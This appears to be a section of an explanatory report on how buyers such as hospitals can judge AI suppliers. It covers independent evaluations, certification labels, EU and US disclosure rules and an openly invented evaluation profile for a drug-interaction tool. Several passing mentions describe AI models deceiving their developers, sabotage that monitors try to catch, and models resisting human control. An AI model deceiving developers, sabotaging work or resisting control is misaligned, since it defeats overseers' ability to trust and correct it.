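An independent evaluator may also be unable to publish all the evidence it sees. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

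That right is valuable because, without such a notice, a report with half its evidence missing would look the same as a complete one. A reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, but knows which conclusions require that trust.

Access also varies between companies. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A buyer who reads only that both companies have "embedded evaluators" would not learn that the evaluators' access differs.

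Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a format that deployers could use more easily. The AI company would make specific claims about safety, and evaluators would try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. This resembles the "contract" in Jacovi and colleagues' account of trust, since readers learn which promise the evaluators tested. An evaluator could disprove a specific claim, such as that a company's monitors catch a given kind of sabotage 95% of the time, but not a vague one, such as that the company takes safety seriously.

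Most of this work concerns severe risks, such as models that resist human control, rather than how often a product makes ordinary mistakes. A hospital might learn from it that a supplier's statements about risk are honest, but not how often a tool built on the supplier's model misses a dangerous drug combination.

### Do labels improve judgement or only raise trust?

Few buyers will read a long evaluation, so a simple label is an attractive alternative. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label that would certify AI systems. The label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but would do less for worries about the system's performance.

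Participants judged described uses of AI rather than systems that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The study therefore shows that a label can raise trust, but not whether it makes trust better calibrated. Testing calibration would require an experiment with both good and bad systems, in which the label goes mostly to the good ones.

A later experiment, reported in *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024), found a weaker effect. Seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, but they raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Relying on a seal in this way is sensible if people know which institutions run strict tests, but not if they trust an institution only because its name is familiar.

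A safety label is informative only if safe products are more likely to receive it than unsafe ones. Suppose that half of all products on a market are safe enough to use. If an auditor labels 90% of the safe products and 30% of the unsafe ones, then 75% of labelled products are safe, compared with 12.5% of unlabelled ones, and buyers would be right to trust the label. If the auditor labels 90% of both groups, labelled products are no safer than the rest, and any extra trust is unwarranted. The auditor could help buyers by publishing how many applicants it rejects and how often labelled products later fail, although a strict auditor might still reject few applicants if bad suppliers don't apply.

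Longer documentation can help readers who know how to act on it. Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021) found that engineers were better at spotting problems in training data when it came with a structured description. For lay users, the closest comparison is the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which detailed warnings about chatbots lowered trust without making people more confident about when to use AI.

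The most direct evidence that information can improve calibration is still the experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues worded answers to match the model's certainty. That wording applied to each answer, whereas a label applies to the whole product. A label may therefore help a committee decide what to buy, but it can't help a nurse decide which of the product's answers to reject.

### What must suppliers disclose?

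The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give documentation to *downstream providers*, the companies that build products on those models. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and can't do, and it covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, its inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and the data used to develop it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

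A hospital that buys a finished product usually isn't a downstream provider, so it has no right to this documentation. The Act's list of what downstream providers must receive doesn't expressly include safety test results, so a start-up could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model makes false statements about medicine.

The Act requires suppliers to tell deployers more about systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical AI products. The supplier's instructions must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could make the system unsafe. These duties were originally due to apply to many systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

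The United States has a more specific rule for hospitals, which took effect in January 2025. Companies that sell certified health records software have to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include its purpose, the data behind it, how the developer checked it for fairness and how well it performed in tests. If nobody has tested the tool on outside data, the supplier may say that the information isn't available, even though outside results would have warned buyers about Epic's first sepsis model.

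The rule sets no minimum for accuracy, and doctors may never open the screen that displays the facts. But a hospital's technical staff can compare those facts with their own results, and even an admission that no outside test exists is useful. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements for AI as part of a wider cut in regulation. Hospitals that want the information would do well to ask for it in their contracts, whether or not the rule requires it.

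General laws against deception also apply to what suppliers choose to disclose, as the Texas settlement with Pieces showed. Suppliers can be punished for publishing a misleading error rate, but these laws don't require them to publish any error rate.

### A report on one invented hospital tool

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing a single alignment score with an *alignment profile*. The profile contains evidence about the model, about how the system interacts with users, and about how its behaviour changes with the software around it, along with a statement of which uses the evidence supports. This statement is the most unusual part because it requires the supplier to specify the limits of its evidence.

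Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that answers doctors' questions about drug interactions. A pharmacist checks each answer before anyone changes a prescription. The hospital tests the tool on 600 questions that its pharmacists have already answered, and two pharmacists grade the tool's answers without seeing each other's grades. The results in the table are invented.

| Part of the profile | Entry for the hospital tool |
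|---|---|
| Evidence about the model | The model's developer reports 91% on a public medical exam. Nobody has tested this version's exam score independently. |
| Evidence about interaction | Of 600 questions, the tool answered 516 correctly and 24 wrongly, and declined 60. Three wrong answers could have caused serious harm. When 50 extra questions left out a patient's allergies, it asked about them in 44. The cited guideline supported 513 of its 540 answers. The hospital did not test whether the tool remembers a patient's details later in a long conversation. |
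| Effect of the surrounding software | Without the instruction to ask about allergies, the tool asked in only 9 of the 50 cases. With the supplier's cheaper model, wrong answers rose from 24 to 51. |
| Uses that the evidence supports | Questions from doctors about adult inpatients, with a pharmacist's check, using the tested model and instructions. It does not cover children, patients' own questions or use without a pharmacist. |

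The supplier could accurately describe the 24 wrong answers as 4% of all questions or as 29% of the 84 questions that the tool didn't answer correctly. The second figure is the tool's hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition. The profile gives the counts, so a reader can calculate either figure and see which one an advertisement has used.

The hospital can also use the counts to estimate the uncertainty in the error rates. With 24 errors in 600 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate is about 2.7% to 5.9%. Three serious errors give a rate of 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 1.5%. If doctors ask the tool 200 questions a day, the hospital should expect between one serious error every three days and three a day, before the pharmacists check the answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors the pharmacists catch and how often doctors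 make errors without the tool, so the hospital should measure both.

The exam score is the least useful entry for this decision, although it is the most likely to appear in an advertisement. The third row is short but important because it shows that much of the tool's caution about allergies comes from one instruction, which the supplier could delete in an update without changing the model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues haven't tested whether buyers make better decisions with a profile than with a single score. Kuehnert and colleagues found that some public officials already struggle to interpret suppliers' technical answers, and a longer form could make this worse. The length of a profile could even become a cue, like the length of a system card. The hospital could reduce the problem by giving each group only what it needs. Doctors need to know which uses the evidence supports and which kinds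 of question the tool gets wrong, while the purchasing committee needs the error counts and the comparison with current practice.

The profile also goes out of date. In this example, switching to a cheaper model more than doubled the number of wrong answers, but the doctors might not have noticed any difference in how the answers read. The hospital could require advance notice from the supplier of any change to the model or its instructions, and rerun the same 600 questions before using the new version on the wards.
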